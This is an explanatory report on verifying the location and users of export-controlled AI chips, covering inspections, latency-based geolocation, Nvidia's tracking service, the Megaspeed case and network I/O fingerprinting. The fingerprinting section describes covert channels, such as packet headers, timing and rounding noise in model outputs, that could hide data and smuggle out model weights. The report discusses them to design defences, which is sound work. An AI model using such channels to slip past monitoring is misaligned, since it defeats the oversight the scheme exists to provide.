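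Better inventories would also help. BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require operators to keep inventory logs. In September 2026, data centres in the Validated End-User programme had to keep such logs and report every six months. Avellar and Grunewald, writing that month, suggested extending this duty more widely. Even without a full inventory, an inspector who expects several thousand chips could tell that they are not all there if the building is too small to hold them.

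### Video inspections and short-notice returns

Visits are labour-intensive, and Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky exports and for cases where something else looks wrong. For routine checks, they propose remote video. The verifier can install fixed cameras, each with a cryptographic certificate that proves which device produced the footage. If every camera is in view of another, anyone who covers one will appear on another's recording.

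Arms control offers precedents. The IAEA uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings to watch nuclear material, and United Nations inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at test stands for missile engines. But IAEA inspections in Iraq had concentrated on individual facilities, which contributed to the agency's failure to detect a clandestine nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Similarly, a camera in one server hall can't reveal another hall that the operator has kept secret.

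Where fixed cameras aren't practical, an employee can walk through the building with a camera while an auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask the employee to turn back to a rack they have just passed, open a particular server or hold up a code. Unpredictable requests make it harder to substitute a recording or a video feed that AI generates in real time. Avellar and Grunewald still rate both kinds of video inspection below a visit. The replicas in the Super Micro case would presumably have been even more convincing on video, unless the auditor had also demanded an attestation.

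They also propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and order the owner to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check each chip and return it. A missing or late chip would prompt an investigation.

Data centres regularly remove chips from working servers, so removing one for inspection should not be unusually disruptive. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. At that rate, an operator with 2,000 chips replaces about nine a year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare while it examines the original.

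The short deadline is supposed to show that the chip was already in the country. Meeting it isn't conclusive proof, because a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Customs would slow a smuggler down, and the authors suggest requiring an established courier, whose records would presumably show where it collected the parcel. Embassy staff would also have to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers. The scheme depends on a central register of chips and their owners. BIS doesn't have one and would need help from resellers and foreign governments to include chips that have changed hands abroad.

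### Measuring distance by delay

Verifiers can also test location without moving or visiting the chip. In delay-based location verification, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip an attestation challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a fast reply must have come from nearby.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. In a round trip of *t* milliseconds, a signal can cover at most 200*t* km, and only half of that is the outward journey. This gives an upper limit on the distance *d* between the landmark and the chip:

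*d* ≤ 200*t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* km

If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 km away. For a landmark in Singapore, that range includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Indonesia but falls well short of China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds.

The calculation assumes the signal travels through fibre all the way. Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at almost the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit by half. A cautious verifier would use the higher figure.

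| Round trip to a landmark in Singapore | Limit through fibre | Limit at the speed of light in a vacuum | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km | No |
| 4 milliseconds | 400 km | 600 km | No |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only with a link faster than fibre |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

The limit also assumes that the landmark is where the verifier thinks it is, that the landmark's clock is accurate, and that only the chip being checked holds the key. The chip's own clock doesn't matter, because the landmark times the exchange from start to finish.

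Signing the reply also takes time. If the verifier counts this as travel time, the distance limit becomes looser but stays valid. Subtracting a standard allowance for signing gives a tighter estimate but can understate the distance. If the verifier subtracts 10 milliseconds and the chip needs only 6, the chip could be 400 km further away than calculated.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because cables take detours and network equipment holds messages in queues. A chip in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, might sometimes take 30 milliseconds to answer. That delay would be compatible with the chip being in Shenzhen but wouldn't show that it was there. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion and registering each chip at a specific site. The authority could then require each chip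 to reply quickly to the nearest landmark and ask the operator to explain any chip that repeatedly fails to do so.

An operator can interfere with the measurement by sending traffic by a roundabout route, which hides the chip's position but can't make it look closer to a landmark than it is. It can also use unusually fast private connections. These could mislead a system that estimates location from typical internet delays, although they can't carry signals faster than light. Someone who takes control of a landmark can falsify the measured times, so the landmarks need protection as much as the chips do.

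The method's largest gap is that it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip in a crate can't respond to a landmark. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that investigations have found smuggling typically happens at this stage. In the usual pattern Grunewald describes there, a shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a country such as Malaysia, and someone then relabels them and ships them to China. Chips smuggled this way may never contact a landmark.

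With a complete register, a chip's failure to respond could become useful evidence. An authority could require every chip to respond from its declared site within a set period after delivery, and investigate those that don't. Some would be spares or faulty, and the diverted ones would have been gone for some time by then, but investigators would know which serial numbers to look for.

The method is cheap by industry standards. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip software would cost under $1 million and that the landmark network would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100.

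### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia has developed its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported in December 2025 that customers would be able to install the software, which estimates which country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presents it mainly as a way for data centres to monitor their equipment and sells no separate anti-smuggling product.

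Nvidia described the finished service in a technical post in May 2026. The customer installs a small program on its servers that sends data such as temperature, power use and faults to Nvidia's cloud. Chips can also sign a report on their firmware and settings, which Nvidia compares with the expected values once a day or on request. Customers can view their chips by site, but the post describes no delay-based test of location. If the site comes from what the customer enters when enrolling the machines, the customer could enter a false one and the chips' signed reports would still be genuine.

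Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, it offers only monitoring. The H100 prototype suggests that the chip itself is not what prevents attestation.

Participation in Fleet Intelligence was voluntary at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to be a meaningful control on smuggling because operators could decline. Nvidia has since partly addressed that objection. In early November 2026, it made enrolment a condition for new cloud partners in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia as Chinese chip smuggling draws scrutiny*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds (companies whose main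 business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers would use it to show BIS auditors the identity and location of their chips.

Nvidia's announcement included neither a starting date nor the method for verifying location, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. Nvidia also did not disclose any penalty for operators that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The service covered just over 100,000 chips, whereas Scher and Thiergart had already counted millions of AI chips in circulation in 2024.

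Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the results. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation for suspected diversion, by saying Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips it deployed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, but Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List on 23 November. The listing doesn't prove that Nvidia miscounted, but Nvidia's own count can't settle a dispute about its customer.

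Counts also go out of date when chips are moved. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* relays a Bloomberg report of Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, a server maker, confirmed that it had shipped those servers to a customer in Malaysia, so an inspection on the day they arrived there could have found nothing wrong.

### The Chip Security Act

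Congress may require location checks by law. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs to keep them out of China's clutches* quotes the original text, which gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export, using techniques "feasible and appropriate" at the time. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and the Commerce Department would have to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

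The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include it in the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*. It was not yet law, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

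The Act's effect would depend on which method the Commerce Department accepts. Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), the text allows site inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chip itself. A sworn statement adds a penalty for lying, but the information still comes from the company. Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review, calls the chip signal the hardest option to evade and adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, found it the cheapest.

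The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, although they never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses similar technology to track its own AI chips across its data centres.

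These examples make it hard to argue that the technology is unworkable. The objection that it is untested is stronger, because Alphabet controls both the chips and the buildings and has no reason to deceive itself. Nobody appears to have published a trial against an operator that was trying to defeat the check. That seems a reason to run such trials before relying on the check, and to keep inspections alongside it.

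Another worry is that a tracking function could let the manufacturer or the American government interfere with foreign data centres. Nvidia says that its software only reads data and that its chips contain no remote off switch. According to Infobae, the Act would reveal where a diverted chip is but would not create a way to disable it. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before connecting, and the worry would apply much more strongly to that bill.

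Nvidia has also disputed the need for tracking. In October 2026 it described the known diversion of controlled American products as insignificant compared with the computing power that China already has. The $510 million alleged in the Super Micro case is hard to call insignificant. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October American authorities arrested a man on charges of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. Courts have not yet tested many of these claims, and the total amount of smuggling is unknown, though better location data would help to measure it.

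### Users in another country

Every method described here checks the hardware, so none addresses remote access. A separate bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, deals with that (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

A data centre in Johor could pass all the tests while a company in Shenzhen uses all of its chips over an ordinary network connection. Officers could find each server in its rack, a randomly chosen chip could reach the embassy within a day, and the rest could respond to the Singapore landmark within a millisecond. The landmark times only its own messages to the chips, so the results don't reveal anything about the tenant's traffic. To identify the tenant, the verifier has to examine the operator's accounts.

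## Checking who uses the computing power

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks an operator in Johor for 700 H100s for 90 days to train a weather-forecasting model. The operator has to find out who the company is, who owns it and whether its stated purpose makes sense. Once the work starts, the operator's logs and bills should show how much computing power the company used. An outside verifier reviews the same files and has to judge whether any users are missing from them.

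Since 19 November 2026, section 744.24 of the US export regulations has covered cloud access above 12 million TPP by restricted-country companies, so earlier sources, which often describe cloud access as unregulated, are out of date. Avellar and Grunewald wrote that the regulations did not directly cover it as of July 2026. BIS had already determined by then that Americans who help to train AI models might need a licence if they knew the work would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for companies from arms-embargoed countries. Avellar and Grunewald had proposed several customer checks in case the law came to cover cloud access, and operators now have a legal reason to carry them out.

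### Identity, owners and lists

For high-risk customers, Avellar and Grunewald would have the supplier collect the company's registration number, each owner's shareholding, the names of directors and top executives, and the address where the chips are. The customer would also sign a statement ruling out use for military purposes or weapons of mass destruction. The supplier would then check the names against several US lists: the Entity List, the Unverified List, the Military End-User List, the Treasury's sanctions lists, and the Denied Persons List, which covers people who have lost their export privileges.

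Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that buys computing capacity, shows how much each of these steps can reveal. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) uses company filings to trace the ownership of Apex, which dates from July 2023. Apex's immediate parent is Cloud Intelligence (Cayman) Holding, and its ultimate parent is the Chinese technology company Alibaba Group Holding. Both parents are registered in the Cayman Islands, so a check of places of registration alone would find no restricted country, but the November rule goes by headquarters, and Alibaba's are in China.

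A search of the lists would have found nothing until 23 November 2026, when BIS added Apex to the Entity List. Officials can only list companies they already know about, so a search will miss a new subsidiary for a while. Tracing the owners works on new companies too, as long as the registries are open and accurate. Doing this by hand is slow, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest commercial platforms that search corporate filings automatically. They warn that a platform with old or incomplete data may miss a concealed owner, and that BIS might eventually have to accredit the platforms.

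A company can influence a host without owning it. The Straits Times also found that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company that runs chips for customers, had pledged computer equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its obligations under a contract. Speedmatrix belongs to Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer suspected of diversion, so a search of Speedmatrix's shareholders would lead to Megaspeed and miss Alibaba. But a customer with a claim on the host's machines may well have a say in whom the host serves, so a careful verifier would also look up the host's creditors.

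The stated purpose is harder to check. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing it with business registers, annual reports and financial statements, preferably through auditors with local expertise, because a customer can falsify the documents it submits. For the company in Johor, an auditor would look for evidence of a weather business. Apex described its activity in its accounts as "providing procurement activities", which would fit almost any purchase. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as low in effectiveness and thorough KYC checks as medium.

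A supplier that wants to avoid scrutiny can also leave a large customer out of the KYC files that an auditor reviews. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS automatically compare the files with export licences and shipping records to find customers who received chips but have no file. That should work for hardware buyers, but it would do little to find unreported cloud tenants, who don't appear in shipping records.

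### How much the customer used

Once the customer is connected, the operator's own records become the main evidence. In what Avellar and Grunewald call a compute provisioning audit, the operator gathers its logs of which chips it allocated to whom, its bills, and any measurements of how busy the chips were. It then calculates each customer's total:

FLOP = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

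Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds. For 700 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, the total is:

10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 700 ≈ 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

The auditor can check the time and the number of chips against the bill, which should be for about 1.5 million chip-hours. Utilisation is harder to check. If the operator can't measure it, Avellar and Grunewald would let the operator assume a standard figure or estimate one from power consumption. If the chips actually ran at 55 per cent, the customer performed 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the standard figure would leave out more than a quarter of the work. The count also depends on the type of number used. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so at the same utilisation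 the count would double.

The November rule limits capacity, so the auditor can check it without utilisation data. Seven hundred H100s come to 11.2 million TPP, just below the threshold, and the auditor can confirm this from the allocation log alone by reading it day by day. If the operator lent the customer another 100 chips for one week, the customer would have 12.8 million TPP that week, above the threshold, but its average over the 90 days would be only 11.3 million.

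Avellar and Grunewald propose that operators report twice a year. BIS might therefore not learn of a January violation until July, long after the customer had finished training its model.

### One customer at five hosts

Now suppose the same company rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators, all for the same 90 days.

| | In each operator's records | In total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 700 | 3,500 |
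| Capacity | 11.2 million TPP | 56 million TPP |
| Chip-hours | 1.5 million | 7.6 million |
| Computing done at 40 per cent utilisation | 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

Even if all five sets of records are accurate and complete, an auditor cannot find the customer's total from any one of them. Five separate clusters are less convenient for training than a single large one because the chips have to exchange a lot of data. However, Scher and Thiergart expect that advances in distributed training could let several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large training run together. Answering users' requests requires hardly any communication between sites.

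Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose a platform on which cloud providers share information, similar to the arrangements banks use to detect fraud across institutions. Each operator would have to report at least the customer's ultimate parent company, the number of chips and the dates. Adding up the five reports would reveal the 3,500 chips. The reports have to name the parent because the customer could sign each contract through a different subsidiary, so the platform would depend on accurate ownership checks.

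Competing operators are unlikely to want to show one another their customer lists. They could instead send the reports to a government agency or an auditor, which would add up the capacity and contact them only when a total looked wrong. It would still be unclear what BIS could do, since adding together capacity at unconnected sites apparently doesn't establish a violation.

### The Megaspeed case

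Megaspeed is accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would be illegal without a licence, and, separately, of renting chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling* notes that Washington allowed such rentals for years, although BIS now claims that its 2023 rule already covered some of them. A verifier would test the first accusation by looking for missing machines and the second by finding out who the tenants are.

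According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, the US Commerce and Justice Departments said in a joint statement that their inquiry into Megaspeed began in 2024. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. BIS agents and Singaporean police then carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The departments said only that criminal conduct "may have occurred".

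Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips is limited as evidence because Nvidia has a commercial interest in the result. Counting chips also can't show who uses them remotely.

The best evidence about users comes from Megaspeed's internal records. Reuters reviewed 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Apex appears repeatedly as a customer. One $1.1 billion agreement was to add 44,820 petaflops of capacity by the end of February 2026 (a petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second). Even if those operations used 4-bit numbers, which count least under the TPP formula, the capacity would be about 179 million TPP, nearly 15 times the threshold BIS later set.

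The $13.3 billion total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, so it overstates the amount of business. Reuters couldn't establish which deals went ahead, who ultimately used all the equipment or whether anyone had obtained the necessary export licences.

An auditor could use such files to match hardware orders to customers. For example, Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips, and an agreement with Apex covered 2,248 computing modules. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that Megaspeed bought the entire order for one customer. Other entries would slow the auditor down. Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian companies had about $300 million in cloud contracts with each other, so a tenant list could correctly show a sister company as the tenant while someone else used the chips.

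The host can also be hard to identify. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre belonging to YTL. YTL Power said it was "completely untrue" that its data centres had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers, and that its Johor facilities supplied space, power, cooling and connections. On that account, YTL was a landlord and Speedmatrix was the host. A verifier who asked YTL who its customers were would get Speedmatrix's name and then have to ask Speedmatrix about Alibaba.

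There is less public evidence that chips went to China. Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request. They found no AI chips, only empty server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, a senior Indonesian official told The Straits Times anonymously (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). The same official said investigators believed that much of Megaspeed's hardware had gone on to China, possibly by private jet. The racks could also have been empty because the chips ordered for them were never delivered.

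Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays another New York Times claim that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" decision. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship. If the claim is true, an obvious alternative explanation would be that Nvidia had blocked the parent but overlooked the subsidiary.

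BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List on 23 November. It will refuse licences to supply them by default, according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would become involved in activities against American interests. That standard did not require BIS to prove that anyone had diverted a chip, and Hindustan Times reports that the specific findings behind Apex's listing are unclear. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing.

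Megaspeed's own files listed its largest known customer, and public filings connected that customer to Alibaba. An auditor with access to the contracts could have made the connection in 2024, whatever the investigators find about diversion. The auditor could not have learned from those files whether Megaspeed had other customers it never recorded.

### Testing the logs against other evidence

Suppose the operator with 1.2 million unaccounted chip-hours tells the verifier that nearly 1,700 of its 10,000 chips stood idle all month.

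Electricity use offers one test of that claim. An H100 can draw about 700 watts when busy and far less when idle, so 1,700 busy chips would use up to 1.2 megawatts, not counting cooling. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and chip imports, The Vanguard USA reports. The electricity supplier's readings would be a better test than the operator's disclosure because the operator doesn't control them.

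Power readings are fairly crude evidence. The 10,000 chips together draw up to 7 megawatts, and an operator might blame an excess on hot weather or inefficient cooling. The meter also can't distinguish one tenant from another, so it wouldn't reveal a hidden tenant whose work the operator had recorded under another account. According to Scher and Thiergart, it might become feasible to tell what kind of work the chips are doing from their power consumption, especially if the verifier had temporary access to the customers' code, which would provide labelled examples for comparison.

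Attestation can confirm that a particular chip exists and is switched on, but not that there are no others, because an operator with secret chips won't connect them to the verifier's server. Some chips can run work in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that runs only approved code. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing chips might not be secure enough to rely on this against a state. They saw more promise in attaching a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip. The processor would save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

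Another of their proposals is to restrict the network. The operator would connect chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry a chatbot's answers but not the data that chips exchange during a large training run. The verifier could then rule out such a run without reading anyone's code, but would need physical access to the site and still wouldn't know who received the answers.

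### Recording everything that enters and leaves

A hidden tenant who works remotely needs a network connection to get results out of the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all the data that crosses a data centre's outside connections. The system is designed for an operator and a verifier who distrust each other, such as two rival states.

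The operator would route every external network connection through a gateway device. For each packet of data, the device would compute a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the packet's contents. The same contents always produce the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find different contents that produce it. The device would send only the hashes to the verifier, and the operator would keep the data.

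Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to send the original data for each one to a separate, secure facility, where computers hash the data again and repeat the declared computation to see whether it gives the same output. If the operator has substituted false data, the hashes won't match. When a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier tests *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

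1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With 3,200 tests, the verifier has a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator that misreports one record in a thousand. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre.

An operator could try to hide messages outside a packet's contents. Each packet has a header with delivery information, including a port number that the sender can often choose freely. At 1,000 requests per second, a sender who uses port 5000 for "zero" and 5001 for "one" can send about 10 megabytes a day. Small differences in timing can also carry messages. The device therefore overwrites the free parts of the header with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. To stop either side from choosing the random numbers, each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

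Both sides would normally have to trust the processor that does this work, and it is very hard to prove that a chip has no back door. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem with passive splitters, pieces of glass that divide the light in an optical fibre and send a copy of the signal to each side. Each side then needs to trust only its own processors. The operator can see that only hashes go to the verifier, and the verifier can see that the device used the agreed random numbers.

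If the system works, it commits the operator to one account of what passed through the wires. After enough successful tests, the verifier can also infer that the chips had little time left for undeclared work. The system makes it hard to get the results of secret computing out of the building, but it doesn't prevent the computing itself.

The device also doesn't identify the customer. It hashes the contents of packets but not their headers, which hold the network addresses, and an address might only lead to an intermediary. If the operator recorded the hidden tenant's work under the software firm's account, the hashes would still match and the computation would give the right output. The verifier would need know-your-customer (KYC) checks on the software firm and its clients to discover the substitution.

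This method works only if inspectors monitor the building closely enough to rule out any other connection, including radio and signals sent along power lines, and have another way to find data centres that the operator hasn't declared. Cankaya and colleagues mainly considered an operator that serves a language model to outside customers and can read the traffic. A company that rents out bare chips often can't read its tenants' encrypted data, so the tenants would have to cooperate as well.

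The largest known weakness is that an operator could hide data in the model's answers. Repeating a computation doesn't always give the same text, because chips can round numbers differently from one run to the next, so the verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies. An operator could use these to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. At a data centre with 200,000 busy chips, this would add up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. With 10,000 chips, it would take about 46 days. Both figures assume the worst case, in which every chip is producing text and the operator controls all of it. Software that gives exactly reproducible answers already exists, and Cankaya and colleagues expect it to reduce the amount of data an operator could hide.

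Nobody has reported building the device. Cankaya and colleagues tested a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single line at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. But many of the parts are already in commercial use. The German stock exchange uses dozens of similar network taps to record the times of trades. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, and they want security specialists to try to defeat the device.

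Storage seems unlikely to be an obstacle. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, an operator with 100,000 chips would have to store 1,260 petabytes of data a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than one per cent of the cost of a data centre that size.

### What a verifier can learn without seeing the work

Customers have good reasons to object to audits. Their code, data and models are trade secrets, and even a bill can reveal to a competitor how much they are spending on a new product. What the verifier needs to see depends on the rule being checked.

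A verifier can check the capacity threshold from the tenants' parent companies, chip numbers and dates, none of which reveals what anyone was computing. The operator could replace tenants' names with codes and let the verifier examine the ownership documents for a random sample on site, without taking copies. Checking the exemption for recommender systems is more intrusive, because someone would have to inspect the work or repeat it in a sealed facility that reports only whether it matched the declaration.

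Hashes can also reveal the data they are computed from. A verifier can hash many likely messages and look for matches, even though it can't work backwards from a hash to the data. If each hash covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, a table of 200,000 hashes could be enough to read everything the model wrote. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised machine could recover meaningful passages of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or computing each hash over about 100 packets.

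An operator could use the same technique for its list of tenants. Every night it would add some random characters to the current list, to prevent guessing, and send the verifier a hash of the result. The verifier would learn nothing from the hash, but at the next audit the operator would have to produce the list that matched it. The operator could no longer delete a tenant after hearing that inspectors were coming, but it could still leave a tenant off the list from the first night.

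## Accredited private auditors

Even if an operator commits to a tenant list every night, someone still has to visit and ask for the list. BIS has few people to send. It conducts about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all the goods it controls, and it has one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Aarne and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that private firms do the inspections. BIS would accredit the firms, and companies that import chips would have to hire one.

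### How the scheme would work

An audit firm would apply to BIS for accreditation and submit an audit plan describing how it would look for diversion. An importer of AI chips would then hire one of the accredited firms. The firm would carry out its plan and report any evidence of a violation to BIS. BIS could penalise the firm if it failed to do this work.

BIS could write this duty into individual licences. It could also create a licence exception that lets exporters ship without applying for a licence if the buyer has an approved auditor. Buyers would accept inspection in return for quicker supply, much as they did under the Data Center Validated End-User programme. Aarne and Grunewald point to BIS's experience with the wider Validated End-User scheme, in which it vets companies, reads their reports, coordinates site visits and withdraws approvals. They estimate, with high uncertainty,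 that three full-time staff could start the auditor programme in two to five months and that six to 14 could run it.

The standard method would be a random visit, in which the inspector checks that the number of servers matches the number expected, then picks a few to examine closely. Firms would be free to develop cheaper methods. Likely applicants include the big accounting firms, testing and certification companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, new specialist firms, and manufacturers. Manufacturers seem a poor choice if they would be inspecting their own customers.

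No accreditation system existed when Avellar and Grunewald wrote in September 2026, and the November rule relies on suppliers and operators to do the checking. The closest equivalent to an accredited auditor is the laboratory that tests chips before they are exported to China under the January rule. According to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, relevant expertise and no financial stake in the company receiving the chips. The same rule requires the applicant to list its remote users from eight destinations, including China and Russia, according to the Federal Register. Checking that list is not part of the laboratory's job, but an export auditor could do it.

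Resale complicates any scheme that requires importers to hire auditors, because an importer could sell its chips a month after delivery and leave its auditor with nothing to inspect. Under current law, a chip designer or server maker isn't liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless it knows that the reseller intends to divert them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each advanced chip, in which the latest holder is responsible if a chip goes missing. If BIS combined this with the auditor requirement, the duty to hire an auditor could pass to each new owner along with the chip.

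### What a 95 per cent chance of detection requires

Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. Over six months, that makes 420 inspections. Suppose the auditors choose each site independently, and each visit accounts for a fraction *p* of the million chips. Then:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>420</sup> = 0.95

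*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/420</sup> ≈ 0.0071

Each visit therefore has to account for about 0.7 per cent of the chips, or 7,100. The average chip would be checked three times in six months. This repetition is necessary because each site is chosen independently at random, so inspectors return to some sites and miss others.

The result depends heavily on how many chips a visit covers:

| Chips each visit accounts for | Chance of detection in six months at 70 visits a month | Visits a month needed for 95 per cent |
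|---|---|---|
| 160 | 6.5 per cent | 3,120 |
| 1,000 | 34 per cent | 500 |
| 2,500 | 65 per cent | 200 |
| 7,100 | 95 per cent | 70 |
| 20,000 | Over 99.9 per cent | 25 |

The estimate assumes that auditors inspect sites with more chips more often. This covers more chips per visit, but small sites are visited less often. Suppose half of the million chips are in ten data centres of 50,000 each and the other half are in 500 data centres of 1,000 each. If auditors choose sites in proportion to their chips, then within six months they will almost certainly visit every large site, but each small site has only a 34 per cent chance of a visit. A random chip then has about a 67 per cent chance of detection.

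The auditors could cover more chips by not visiting any site twice. With the same 420 visits, they could go once to all ten large sites and to 410 of the small ones, which would cover 91 per cent of the chips. If no site gets a second visit, visits need to cover an average of only 2,260 chips to reach 95 per cent. But an operator who has just had a visit would know that it won't get another in that round, so auditors would need to reserve some visits for surprise returns. The estimate of 70 a month therefore seems attainable if the average visit covers between 2,300 and 7,100 chips, depending on how the auditors choose sites. Larger hosts would meet this easily. The 2,248 servers that Speedmatrix ordered, for example, would hold about 18,000 chips at the usual eight per server.

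All these figures assume that a visit accounts for every chip on the site. Counting servers would be enough if stolen machines left empty slots, but replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro case would fill those slots. Suppose an inspector at a site with 7,100 chips tests 20 servers, which hold 160 chips. If the operator has replaced a single chip with a dummy, the inspector has a 2.3 per cent chance of testing it. The first row of the table then applies, and the chance of detection within six months falls to 6.5 per cent.

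Bulk diversion is much easier to catch. If a tenth of the servers are replicas, a random sample of 20 has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) of including at least one. Catching bulk diversion also matters more than catching the diversion of a single chip, because training a large model takes many chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues on these grounds that random audits would probably be enough.

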